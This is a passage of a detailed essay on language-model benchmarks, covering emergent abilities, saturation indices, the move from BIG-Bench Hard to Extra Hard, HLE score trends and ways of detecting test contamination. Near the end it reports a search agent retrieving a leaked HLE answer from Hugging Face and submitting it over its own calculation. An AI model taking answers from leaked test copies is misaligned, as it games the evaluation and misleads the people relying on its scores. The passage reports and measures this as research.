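On the three multiple-choice tasks, however, as the models grew they gave more probability to the wrong answers as well as the right ones. The average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers separated only at a certain size, where accuracy also rose. The earlier improvement in loss therefore does not clearly show that the models were getting better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and that ability may have appeared only when accuracy rose. One of the three tasks had only 32 questions, so this evidence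 is suggestive at best.

The researchers also tried metrics that give partial credit for overlapping words, and three tasks with written answers still showed jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, are themselves sharp, since both fell steeply in simulations when the error rate per token rose slightly.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence. The researchers trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 datasets. They plotted scores against pre-training loss, the average error in predicting the training text, rather than against model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well.

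On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a set of math word problems in English and in Chinese. For MMLU and C-Eval, the researchers also used a continuous metric, the probability of the correct option, and found the same pattern.

Du and colleagues therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. This definition accounts for small models that overtake larger ones by training for longer. But the threshold of 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens, so another laboratory can't use it as a warning level. Scores climbed gradually once loss fell below the threshold, though a forecast based on the flat part of the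 curve would still have missed the rise.

It is also unclear which ability appeared at the bend. Madaan and colleagues' comparison of MMLU formats suggests that small models may know some of the material before they can answer by picking a letter. Du and colleagues attribute the bend to MMLU's difficulty, because scores on an easier reading test with a similar format improved from the start. Both explanations could be partly right.

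Clearer cases of abrupt ability come from artificial tasks. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) examines a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, cannot solve unless it has a minimum number of layers. No choice of metric will remove that limit. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Such results show that not every jump comes from the metric, and Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed otherwise. The results do not show whether performance on tasks involving sarcasm or Persian improves in the same way.

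### The same training recipe with different luck

Most published curves use one training run at each model size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. In one experiment, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers.

At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that worked on the longer numbers and those that had not. The share of successful runs increased with model size, and the rise was gradual over most of the range. For a single seed, performance across sizes could jump suddenly, rise smoothly or go up and down.

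Suppose the chance that a run succeeds is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive model sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a clean switch from failure to success, even though the chance of success rises in equal steps. Another researcher using the same recipe might see the switch at a different size.

The two groups remained under a continuous measure of error, so each model either had learned the method or had not. The distribution itself also changed abruptly once, when successful runs first appeared at three layers. Most runs did not succeed until the models were larger, though. A published curve may therefore jump at a size well above the smallest that can learn the task.

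Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a real language model. They made 80 copies of the half-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, reset the final layers of each at random, and trained them further on a mixture that was 10% MMLU questions. Some copies scored near zero because they couldn't produce an answer in the right format, while others reached 25% or more. When they used the 1.5-billion-parameter version, all the copies performed at around chance or better. Repeating the full training of a large model 80 times would be far too expensive, so nobody knows how much luck contributed to the jumps that GPT-3 and PaLM made on BIG-bench.

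### Two hundred chances to find a jump

A large battery will contain some striking curves by chance. Suppose that noise and a small number of model sizes give each task a 1% chance of looking like a jump when there is none. If the tasks are independent, the probability of at least one false jump among 200 is

$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 0.87$$

and the expected number is two. If false jumps tend to occur together, because the same unlucky model takes every task, the probability of at least one is lower but the expected number is still two.

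Tasks with few questions are especially prone to this. A model that guesses on 32 four-option questions has about a 4% chance of scoring above 40%, which takes 13 or more right answers. With 250 questions, its chance of reaching 40% is less than one in a million.

Noise at this level can't explain 67 emergent tasks out of 210. Noise is a more serious problem when someone searches the battery for the most impressive curve and presents it alone. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that the search can also extend over metrics and model families. They put the total at about a million combinations, but their rough figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families multiply to 88,000, and BIG-bench does not use every metric on every task.

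BIG-bench's choice of tasks adds another selection effect. Its organisers wanted tasks that the models of the time failed, so many scores started near the floor, and such scores have to look flat before they rise. A battery of easier tasks would have produced more smooth curves. We therefore cannot use the figure of 67 out of 210 to estimate what share of all abilities emerge suddenly.

Researchers can guard against false jumps by naming the tasks they expect to jump before they see any scores from the larger models. They can also train more model sizes around the suspected jump, with several seeds at each size, and write enough items to detect success rates below 1%. Finally, they can repeat the test on a similar task, such as the same kind of sum with new numbers and wording. If each task independently has a 1% chance of a false jump, requiring both tasks in a pair to jump lowers the expected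 number of false jumps among 200 pairs from 2 to 0.02.

The short arithmetic problems in BIG-bench pass a weaker version of this test. Scores jumped for both GPT-3 and LaMDA, so noise probably doesn't explain the jump on that task. But the metric still might, because a strict scoring rule would produce a jump in both model families.

### Flat curves that rose with another prompt

A flat curve is no more conclusive than one that jumps. Wei and colleagues found no model better than chance on 45 BIG-bench tasks, including multistep arithmetic, following directions and working out who is lying. Suzgun and colleagues included all three in BIG-Bench Hard in 2022 and tested models on that set using prompts with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. With these prompts, scores rose with model size on several tasks where they had stayed flat.

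Schaeffer and colleagues, in their study of invalid reasoning in prompts, re-examined these results for Codex and found that its high average came from large gains on algorithmic tasks. On language tasks, the gains were modest and some scores fell.

The benefit of step-by-step prompting also depends on model size. In the results that Wei and colleagues collected, it beat direct answering on mathematical word problems only in models with around 100 billion parameters. The same series of models can therefore have a flat performance curve with one prompt and a jump with another.

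### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

BIG-bench's records can be used to test the claim that emergence is unpredictable. Ye and colleagues checked their score predictor separately on the tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. It explained 94% of the variance in scores on those tasks and 95% on the others. This percentage depends on how widely scores vary within each group, so the one-point difference means little. One of the standard examples of emergence, a set of arithmetic problems, was among the most predictable tasks.

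But these predictions only filled gaps in a table, and the predictor's training data often included another family of models making the same jump. Forecasters have no such evidence about a model larger than any that exists. For the largest PaLM model, the predictor explained only 15% of the variance, and its typical error was about 27 points on a 100-point scale.

Training the predictor on a tenth of that model's results raised the figure from 15% to 68% for the rest. Developers could probably use this method to skip much of the testing of a large model, but only after building it. The predictor also erred in the other direction, and some of its worst predictions were of jumps that never happened.

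A failed forecast shows only that one method failed, and there are better methods than extending a flat line. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend smooth metrics, or test sets large enough to measure rare successes. In the ten-token example, a developer with 10,000 items would see a clear trend across the three weakest models, with about 10, 60 and 280 exact matches, while a developer with 100 items might see 0, 1 and 3. If luck in training matters as much as Zhao and colleagues suggest, a forecaster also has to estimate separately the chance that a run will learn the task and how well the successful runs will perform.

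Another approach is to train a small model directly on the task. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Snell and colleagues in which such training made abilities appear in smaller models. If more of this training predictably lowers the size at which an ability appears, developers could use small models to estimate how large a model must be to show the ability without the extra training.

Most of this evidence comes from models that only learned to predict text. Reasoning models are also trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and their developers can vary the amount of that training and the time a model spends on each question. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a shift in these models from carrying out procedures to planning a strategy. A definition of emergence that compares smaller models with larger ones does not cover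 changes within a model of fixed size. To find jumps there, researchers would need to plot scores on individual tasks against the amount of reinforcement learning or the length of the reasoning. HLE's organisers plotted accuracy against reasoning length, but they averaged over many questions, which can hide jumps on particular kinds of problem.

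## What is lost when models near the top of the scale

No score can exceed 100%, so every curve on a battery eventually flattens, whether it rose gradually or in a jump. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models' scores are so close together near the top that they can no longer use it to tell the models apart. The models may still be improving at that point. A model that goes from 98% to 99% gains only one point but makes half as many errors, which matters to anyone who relies on it.

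Detecting an improvement near the top also takes far more items. A model that gets 80% of items right makes half as many errors as one that gets 60%, and the gap between their scores equals its 95% margin of error with about 40 independent items. A model that gets 99% also makes half as many errors as one that gets 98%, but the gap equals its margin of error only with about 1,130 items.

### An index of saturation

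In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a test saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that maximum, they call the test stagnated, because a new kind of model might still outperform the rest.

Their index starts from the gap between the best model's score, $s_1$, and the fifth-best model's, $s_5$, and divides it by its standard error:

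$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}}},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items. $S$ equals 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. The researchers call saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above.

The exponent $\alpha$ controls how much a test's length counts. The usual formula for a standard error has $\alpha=1$. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5, which replaces the number of items with its square root. Some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of items and would look unsaturated under the usual formula because of their size alone.

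Consider a test with 6,511 items, the size of BIG-Bench Hard, on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth 88%. The square root of 6,511 is about 81, so the standard error of the gap is 4.7 points, $R$ is 0.85 and $S$ is 0.49, a moderate value. With all 6,511 items in the formula, the standard error is only 0.5 points, $R$ is 7.6 and $S$ is practically zero. The same two scores on tests of other lengths give these values:

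| Number of items | S with α = 0.5 | S with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.0001 |
| 6,511 | 0.49 | Under 0.0001 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | Under 0.0001 |

With $\alpha=0.5$, the index measures how closely the scores are bunched, not whether the differences between them are statistically significant. If the best model scores 92% on 6,511 items, saturation counts as high once the fifth model is within 2.7 points, yet a 2.7-point gap is more than five standard errors by the usual formula. A benchmark can therefore count as highly saturated even though its items reliably separate the first model from the fifth.

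A better argument for shrinking the number of items is that items within a task are related. In the earlier BIG-Bench Hard example, the 6,511 items were equivalent to about 136 independent ones for a claim about new tasks, which is not far from 81. But HLE's 2,500 questions come from nearly 1,000 contributors, so treating them as 50 discards most of the evidence. A correction based on the actual groups of items would suit both tests.

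The researchers sorted the benchmarks into five categories, but only 18.3% stayed in the same category when $\alpha$ changed from 0.5 to 1. When the index was based on the top three models instead of five, 48.3% did. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in both cases. We can therefore put some trust in the index's ranking of benchmarks by saturation, but a count of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on the chosen settings.

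The index also leaves out the second condition in the definition. The researchers use the best score so far as their estimate of the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. If the top five models on a 2,500-question exam scored between 3% and 5%, $S$ would be 0.77, although 95% of the exam remained unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues warn against reading such a cluster of low scores as a sign that models have solved the task.

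### Which tests saturate

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text-only benchmarks, most of which had appeared in at least five reports from major AI developers. Saturation was high or very high for 29 of them (very high for 14). Setting $\alpha=1$ could only have reduced the count of 29, because it increases the effective number of items, which lowers $S$ for every test.

Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers put all the benchmark properties into one regression, age and number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

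The effect of test size is partly built into the formula, since a longer test gets a lower $S$ for the same scores. Writing more items is still sound advice, because a longer test can resolve smaller gaps. The effect of age has several possible explanations. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers keep optimising their models for the same fixed target. But older tests were also written for weaker models, and general progress would have raised scores to the top of the scale even if no developer had paid attention to the test.

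The researchers found no detectable difference between the 56 public tests and the 4 private ones, and they advise benchmark creators not to rely on secrecy alone. Four private tests are far too few to support this. If two of the four were saturated, the true saturation rate among private tests could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The comparison would probably look the same whether hiding the questions helped a lot or not at all.

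Crowdsourced tests were more saturated than others in the raw comparison, but they were also older. Akhtar and colleagues think expert curation helps, since expert-curated tests were less saturated than others of similar age, and they give BIG-Bench Hard as an example. But volunteers wrote the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard and researchers only selected them afterwards, so it could as easily count as a crowdsourced test that has lasted well.

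The full BIG-bench is not among the 60 benchmarks, because the researchers could not find enough current leaderboard data for it. They still suggest that its breadth protects it by making narrow optimisation harder. That is plausible, but none of their measurements test it.

### From BIG-Bench Hard to BIG-Bench Extra Hard

The BIG-bench tasks have gone through two rounds of selection and replacement. In 2022, Suzgun and colleagues kept 23 tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater, and called the set BIG-Bench Hard. By early 2025, the latest models scored above 90% on it. Kazemi and colleagues report that developers had stopped using it to evaluate new models.

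Some of the tasks have weaknesses that make high scores easier to reach. Eight of the 23 have only two possible answers, and another five have at most five, so a program that guessed at random would average at least 22% over the tasks. Others allow shortcuts. In one, the model reads a list of drawing commands and names the resulting shape, and the answer is a triangle whenever the list contains three commands of a certain type. The questions are also short, at 700 characters on average, and most need only a few steps of reasoning.

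To build BIG-Bench Extra Hard, Kazemi and colleagues replaced every task with a harder one from the same area of reasoning. They tested each draft task on two Google models, one general-purpose and one that reasons at length, and revised it until both scored below 70%.

Making a task longer did not always make it hard enough. One task in BIG-Bench Hard asks whether expressions such as "(not True) or False" are true. The researchers first wrote much longer expressions, but their reference model stayed accurate by treating each one as a line of Python code. In the final version, parts of the expression are statements in words or mathematics, and the model has to judge whether each is true before combining them.

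The new tasks again left plenty of room for improvement. The top scores were 23.9% for a general-purpose model and 54.2% for a reasoning model. Because the researchers adjusted the tasks against Google's models, those models may score slightly lower than equally capable rivals, as happened to the models used to filter HLE's questions.

### Why researchers disagree about BIG-Bench Hard

Kazemi and colleagues replaced BIG-Bench Hard because they considered it saturated, but a year later Akhtar and colleagues called it unsaturated. The two groups disagree largely because they define saturation differently. Kazemi and colleagues look at the level of the scores, and a model at 92% has little room to improve. Akhtar and colleagues look at the spread among the top models. If the top five ranged from 92% to 88%, their saturation index would be 0.49, well below their threshold of 0.7. A test can therefore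 have little room left to measure future progress and still separate current models.

The spread may also come from incomplete data. Once developers stop reporting scores on a test, the five best results on a public leaderboard can come from models of different ages, whose scores differ more than those of the current leaders. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that many leaderboards omit new models. To settle the question, someone would have to run the five best current models on BIG-Bench Hard under the same conditions.

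Whether a test is saturated depends on which models one compares. A developer of small models for phones might still learn a lot from a test that is useless for choosing between the largest models.

### HLE's scores since its release

HLE's scores started near the bottom of the scale and rose quickly.

| Date | Questions | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Full exam | 8.0% |
| April 2025 | Text-only questions | 18.6% |
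| About a year after release | Full exam | 38.3% |
| May 2026 | Full exam | 46.4% |
| October 2026 | HLE-Diamond | 68% |

The first figure is for o1 and the third is for Gemini 3 Pro. The second comes from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), which leaves out the questions with images. This probably makes little difference to the trend, since o1's scores with and without those questions were only 0.2 points apart.

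In the results that Scale AI published on 1 May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest at 46.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was second at 44.3%. The 2.1-point gap is smaller than its margin of error, which is about 2.8 points if we treat the two scores as independent. A second measure taken from the same answers, calibration error, separated the models more clearly. It measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy, and it was 51% for Gemini and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

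More than half of the exam was still unsolved at that point, though a perfect score was never possible because some answer keys are wrong (16 of the 99 physics questions that *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed). Even so, by October 2026 Artificial Analysis listed HLE among its legacy evaluations. Its index now uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 public questions that Artificial Analysis (2026) attributes to HLE's original organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Each model answers each question once, without tools.

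When it removed GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave saturation as the reason. It described the move to HLE-Diamond as an upgrade to a "refined" version but did not explain how the 1,000 questions were selected.

In late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led on HLE-Diamond with 68%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. The two leaders compare differently on the reasoning and knowledge halves of the test:

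| Model | Reasoning | Knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |

Opus's lead comes entirely from the knowledge questions. If 80% of the questions had tested reasoning, the lead would have been 1.6 points instead of 4. Splitting the questions evenly between knowledge and reasoning is a choice about weights, and so is giving mathematics 41% of the questions in HLE.

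### Comparing scores across a replacement

The best score rose by about 22 points between May and October 2026, partly because the models improved and partly because the questions were different. Removing faulty questions would by itself have raised the scores. When Zhai and colleagues repaired HLE's questions and answers, the same models gained 7 to 10 points on average.

An evaluator can separate the two changes by giving the same models both versions of the test. Artificial Analysis reports such a comparison for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge and invented answers, after it removed saturated questions and corrected faulty ones. Scores on the new version were 2 points lower on average, but the median drop was 0.6 points, so a few models must have lost much more than the rest. Adding 2 points to every new score would overcorrect for most models and undercorrect for those few.

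If enough models have taken both an old test and a new one, an evaluator can fit a line that converts scores on one into scores on the other. If two models score 40% and 50% on the old test and 55% and 70% on the new one, then 85% on the new test corresponds to 60% on the old. This works when both tests draw on the same mix of abilities. When they don't, models with equal scores on the old test will have different scores on the new one, so no single line can fit them all.

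Artificial Analysis' index gives a reason to expect this problem. Under version 4.3, the best open-weight model (one whose parameters the public can download, or soon will be able to) was 3 points behind the leader. Under version 5, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader, Opus (46 to 58). The old tests may have hidden a real difference because the best models had bunched near the top, or the new tests may contain more of what Kimi is bad at. Kimi scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, 31 points behind Opus, but it beat every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks that the company kept from the previous version. The gap between open and closed models therefore depends a great deal on which tests the index includes.

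Dropping the easiest questions also widens the gaps between models' scores, even when their answers stay the same. CritPt v2 has 70 research problems in physics. Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts, and it scores models on the other 40. GPT-6 Astra gets 72% of these and Opus 61%. If both models would also solve the 30 easy problems every time, their scores on all 70 would be 84% and 78%. Removing the easy problems therefore widens the gap from 6 points to 11, but either way it equals between four and five problems. The shorter test costs less to run and looks less saturated, but it separates the two models no more reliably, because the margin of error on the gap grows in the same proportion.

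BIG-Bench Extra Hard kept the areas of reasoning covered by the old tasks, as Kazemi and colleagues intended, but it changed the skills tested within each area as well as the difficulty. In one old task, the model answers simple questions about a small table of penguins. In its replacement, the table is large and a faulty program has overwritten some of the values, which the model has to correct before it can calculate anything. In another old task, the model has to close a sequence of brackets, while in the new one it has to find the first mistake in someone else's attempt. A fall in score from 90% to 24% therefore doesn't measure how much harder the new questions are in any single skill.

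The old and new scores estimate different universe scores in both families of tests. HLE and HLE-Diamond are the closer pair because they share a source, but the new set has different weights and probably fewer faulty questions. BIG-Bench Extra Hard shares no tasks with BIG-Bench Hard, so the two could be linked only through models tested on both. Keeping a few old tasks in each new version would make the link easier to check.

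Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index, intended to track models over time on one continuous scale. Any such scale depends on assumptions about how its tests are related, and it will be least certain where few models have scores on both the old and new tests.

### What a perfect score proves

Akhtar and colleagues argue that saturation can be good news if a test is well designed and measures a clearly defined skill, because it may mean that models have mastered the skill. They are right, but a score at the ceiling is evidence of mastery only for the kinds of items in the test, and the number of items limits how precise that evidence is.

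If a model gets all $n$ independent items right, its true failure rate on similar items could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. For a task with 250 items, that is 1.2%. A company that used the model for such work a thousand times a day could therefore see about 12 errors a day despite the perfect score.

The shortcuts in BIG-Bench Hard are a more serious problem. If a model has learned that three commands of a certain type always mean a triangle, it can answer those questions correctly without working out what the commands draw. More questions from the same source would let it use the shortcut more often and make its score look more reliable. To test whether it can work out what the commands draw, an evaluator would have to write questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

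Near-perfect scores can also depend on a lenient scoring rule. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on Humanity's First Exam. Under the strict rule, which requires a model to answer every prompt in a family correctly every time, all 18 scored lower than under the lenient rule, by 7.6 to 80.1 points.

Organisers of a saturated battery could use the same idea before they replace its tasks. They could run each item several times, add close variants and give credit only for consistent success. This would restore some of the spread between models without changing the subject matter, though the new score would measure reliability and would need its own name. The battery would also cost several times as much to run, and a faulty answer key would do more damage, because models would lose credit for a whole family of prompts.

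## What is lost when the tasks enter training data or can be looked up

A model can also score near the top of the scale because it has seen the answers. Researchers use the term "contamination" for a model's exposure to test questions or answers, whether in training or through a web search during the test.

### How answers reach a model

The simplest way for a task to enter training data is as a verbatim copy. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. It contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers were reporting ZebraLogic scores and had filtered the data, but the copies remained. They have since fixed the error.

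Training data can also contain the same problem in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest website. Many of these equivalents were probably written independently. For example, one MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, which plenty of programmers have done without ever hearing of MBPP.

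Practice on look-alike questions can help a model even with questions it has never seen in any form. Researchers trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, and its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When only 4 in 10,000 training items were rewritten questions, their estimate of the natural rate, the unseen half still gained 10 to 11 points. Scores on a related test of detective puzzles stayed flat, but Olmo was close to guessing on that test, which may have been too hard to show any improvement. The researchers also found nothing resembling MuSR in the parts of Olmo's data they searched, so the experiment shows that such practice can raise scores but doesn't establish that published MuSR scores are inflated.

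Whether a score gain from training on similar tasks is misleading depends on which tasks the score is meant to represent. The gain is informative about performance on more questions in MuSR's style, but it would mislead someone who wants to know about reasoning in general.

Finally, a model with web access can find the answers while it is taking the test, even if its training data was perfectly clean.

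### Why an open repository is exposed

BIG-bench's contributors submitted their tasks to a public code repository, often with each answer next to its question. Anyone could copy the files, and each copy made it more likely that web crawlers would collect them for training data. Contributors may also have described their tasks in papers and blog posts, or borrowed material that was already online. If each of the 204 tasks had only a 2% chance of leaking, we would expect about four to leak.

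Restricting downloads of a dataset helps only a little. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, point out that anyone with access can upload a public copy. People also discuss memorable questions. The blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* gives the example of ornithologists debating the answer to a benchmark question about hummingbirds.

### BIG-bench's canary string

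BIG-bench's organisers put a canary string, a long sequence of characters that nobody would type by chance, in the battery's files. Developers could search their training data for the string and discard every document that contained it. The string also helps detect contamination, because a model that can recite it was almost certainly trained on text containing it. Other benchmarks later adopted longer strings that include BIG-bench's, so that one filter would catch them all.

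The filter works only if developers use it and people who copy a task also copy the string. In a footnote to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI disclosed that portions of BIG-bench had been "inadvertently mixed into the training set", and it left the battery out of its reported results. The footnote does not give the number of tasks affected.

A test quoted in jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) suggests that GPT-4 had memorized parts of some BIG-bench tasks. Its base version reproduced large portions of the code without error for four of the 19 tasks tried, including simple arithmetic and the abstract puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could also recite the canary string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports the same of Claude 3 Opus, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

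Reciting the canary string is strong evidence that some document containing it was in the training data. That document may have been a BIG-bench task, a different benchmark or a blog post about testing. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* infers from Gemini's recitation that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. That inference goes too far, because Google has confirmed that it filters out the text of tests rather than documents with canary strings. Even if that filter caught every task, it would let through a blog post that quoted the string.

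GPT-4's recall of task code is better evidence because it concerns the tasks themselves. But a model can recall a task's code without recalling its answers, and the abstract puzzles had also been published separately. We can't determine from this how many points GPT-4 would have gained.

A model's failure to recite the string proves even less, because someone may have copied the tasks without it, or the model may have seen the string too rarely to memorise it.

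Google filters its training data by looking for test content rather than canary strings. The post argues that this will miss benchmarks Google did not think to list, as well as transcripts of models working through the problems. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replies that Google's method is stronger because it can catch a test question in a document that has no canary string. Each method misses documents that the other can catch, so developers should use both.

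### Searching for matching text

The oldest way to detect contamination is to look for long runs of words that appear in both the test and the training data. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 and compared its scores with and without the flagged items. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) concludes that either the check had greatly overestimated contamination or contamination made little difference. Some matches were false alarms, such as palindromes like "kayak" in a task about reversing words. But the check also led the researchers to 132 questions from a test of pronoun understanding that were in the training data in a different format.

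Later researchers showed that rewording test items easily defeats such checks. LMSYS's *Catch me if you can!* (2023) describes a 13-billion-parameter model that reached GPT-4's level on benchmarks after training on paraphrased and translated test items. OpenAI's overlap check found no contamination in the training data.

Spiesberger and colleagues applied several developers' filters to the equivalents they had found in Olmo's data:

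| Filter | Codeforces equivalents removed | MBPP equivalents removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (13-word overlap) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4 (50-character overlap) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Olmo's developers had already filtered this data, so the table covers only equivalents that their filtering missed. The filters might remove a larger share of equivalents from raw data. Outsiders usually cannot run any of these checks, because most developers keep their training data secret.

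### Testing for a preferred order

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, devised a way to detect contamination without access to the training data. It relies on exchangeability, here meaning that the order of a test's questions carries no information. A model that has never seen the file should therefore assign the published order no higher probability than a random one, but a model that has memorised the file will tend to assign it a higher probability.

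The researchers compute the probability that the model assigns to the questions in their published order, then shuffle them $m$ times and repeat the calculation. If $h$ of the shuffled orders are more probable than the published one, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{h+1}{m+1}$$

If none of 99 shuffles is more probable than the published order, $p$ is 0.01. A much smaller value requires a huge number of shuffles, so the researchers also developed a faster version. It divides the questions into blocks, compares each block's published order with the average of its shuffled orders, and tests whether the average difference is above zero.

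To try the method, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. The method detected every set that appeared at least ten times in the training data, and some that appeared only a few times. They then used it on four publicly available models and found little evidence of widespread contamination.

Later studies of multilingual benchmarks found further contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to small open models and reported contamination in all of them except the base version of Google's Gemma. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma did show contamination, which suggests that the benchmark data entered during instruction tuning. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) tests both base and tuned versions for this reason.

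Some of these results could be false alarms. One of the flagged benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each paragraph. Text may be more predictable to a model when related questions are next to each other, even if the model has never seen the file. Organisers can prevent this by shuffling the questions before they publish them.

The test cannot detect whether a model has seen paraphrased or similar questions, or the same questions in a different order. It also requires the probabilities that a model assigns to a given text, which many commercial services do not reveal.

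### Writing a parallel test

Another approach is to write new questions that closely match the old ones and see whether scores drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They hired people to write problems with the same number of steps and similar answers, and a second group solved each one without seeing the intended answer. The final test, GSM1k, contains 1,205 of the 2,108 problems written.

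GSM1k closely matched GSM8k. When people had to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8k problems, so GSM1k was probably no harder.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, and models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse fairly consistently. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8k's text also tended to drop more ($r^2$ = 0.36), which suggests that memorisation explains part of the drop. The leading models showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved over half of the new problems, so contamination accounted for only part of its GSM8k score.

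The work on look-alikes shows a limitation of parallel tests such as GSM1k. If training on GSM8k-style problems improves a model on all problems of that style, its scores on GSM8k and GSM1k will rise together, and the gap between them will stay small. The GSM1k results are therefore good evidence that leading models had not merely memorised GSM8k's answers, but they cannot show how well the models' skill transfers to other kinds of mathematics.

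When new questions appear regularly, their dates allow a similar comparison. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* reports that GPT-4 solved all ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If the old and new problems were equally hard for it, the chance that all ten successes would fall on the old ones would be 1 in 184,756. The recent problems may have been somewhat harder, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

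### Looking up the answers

Once copies of HLE with its answers were online, even questions chosen to resist a web search became easy to look up. Han and colleagues gave HLE to three search agents from Perplexity. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. In one case, an agent compared its own calculation with the answer it had found and submitted the one from the site.

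Agents scored higher on these questions than on the rest, but the questions might have been easier, so the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15 points. Since these questions were only 3.4% of the exam, the effect on the overall score is about half a point (0.034 × 15). That is too small to explain large gains from web access, though it could change the order of two closely matched agents. Other websites may have leaked answers too. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost never retrieved pages from Hugging Face, so the leak would have favored Perplexity's agents.

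Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, found much more exposure in older medical tests. Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch agent retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions tested, which come from Indian medical entrance exams. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical test.

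Wang and colleagues also report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4% on a set of 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE, but this estimate is weak. The agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the 77 questions for which its searches returned no suspicious web addresses, a gap of 4 points. But the detector found explicit answers for only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points to the overall score. The questions with and without suspicious addresses may also have differed in difficulty. On MedMCQA, the agent did better on the questions without such addresses.

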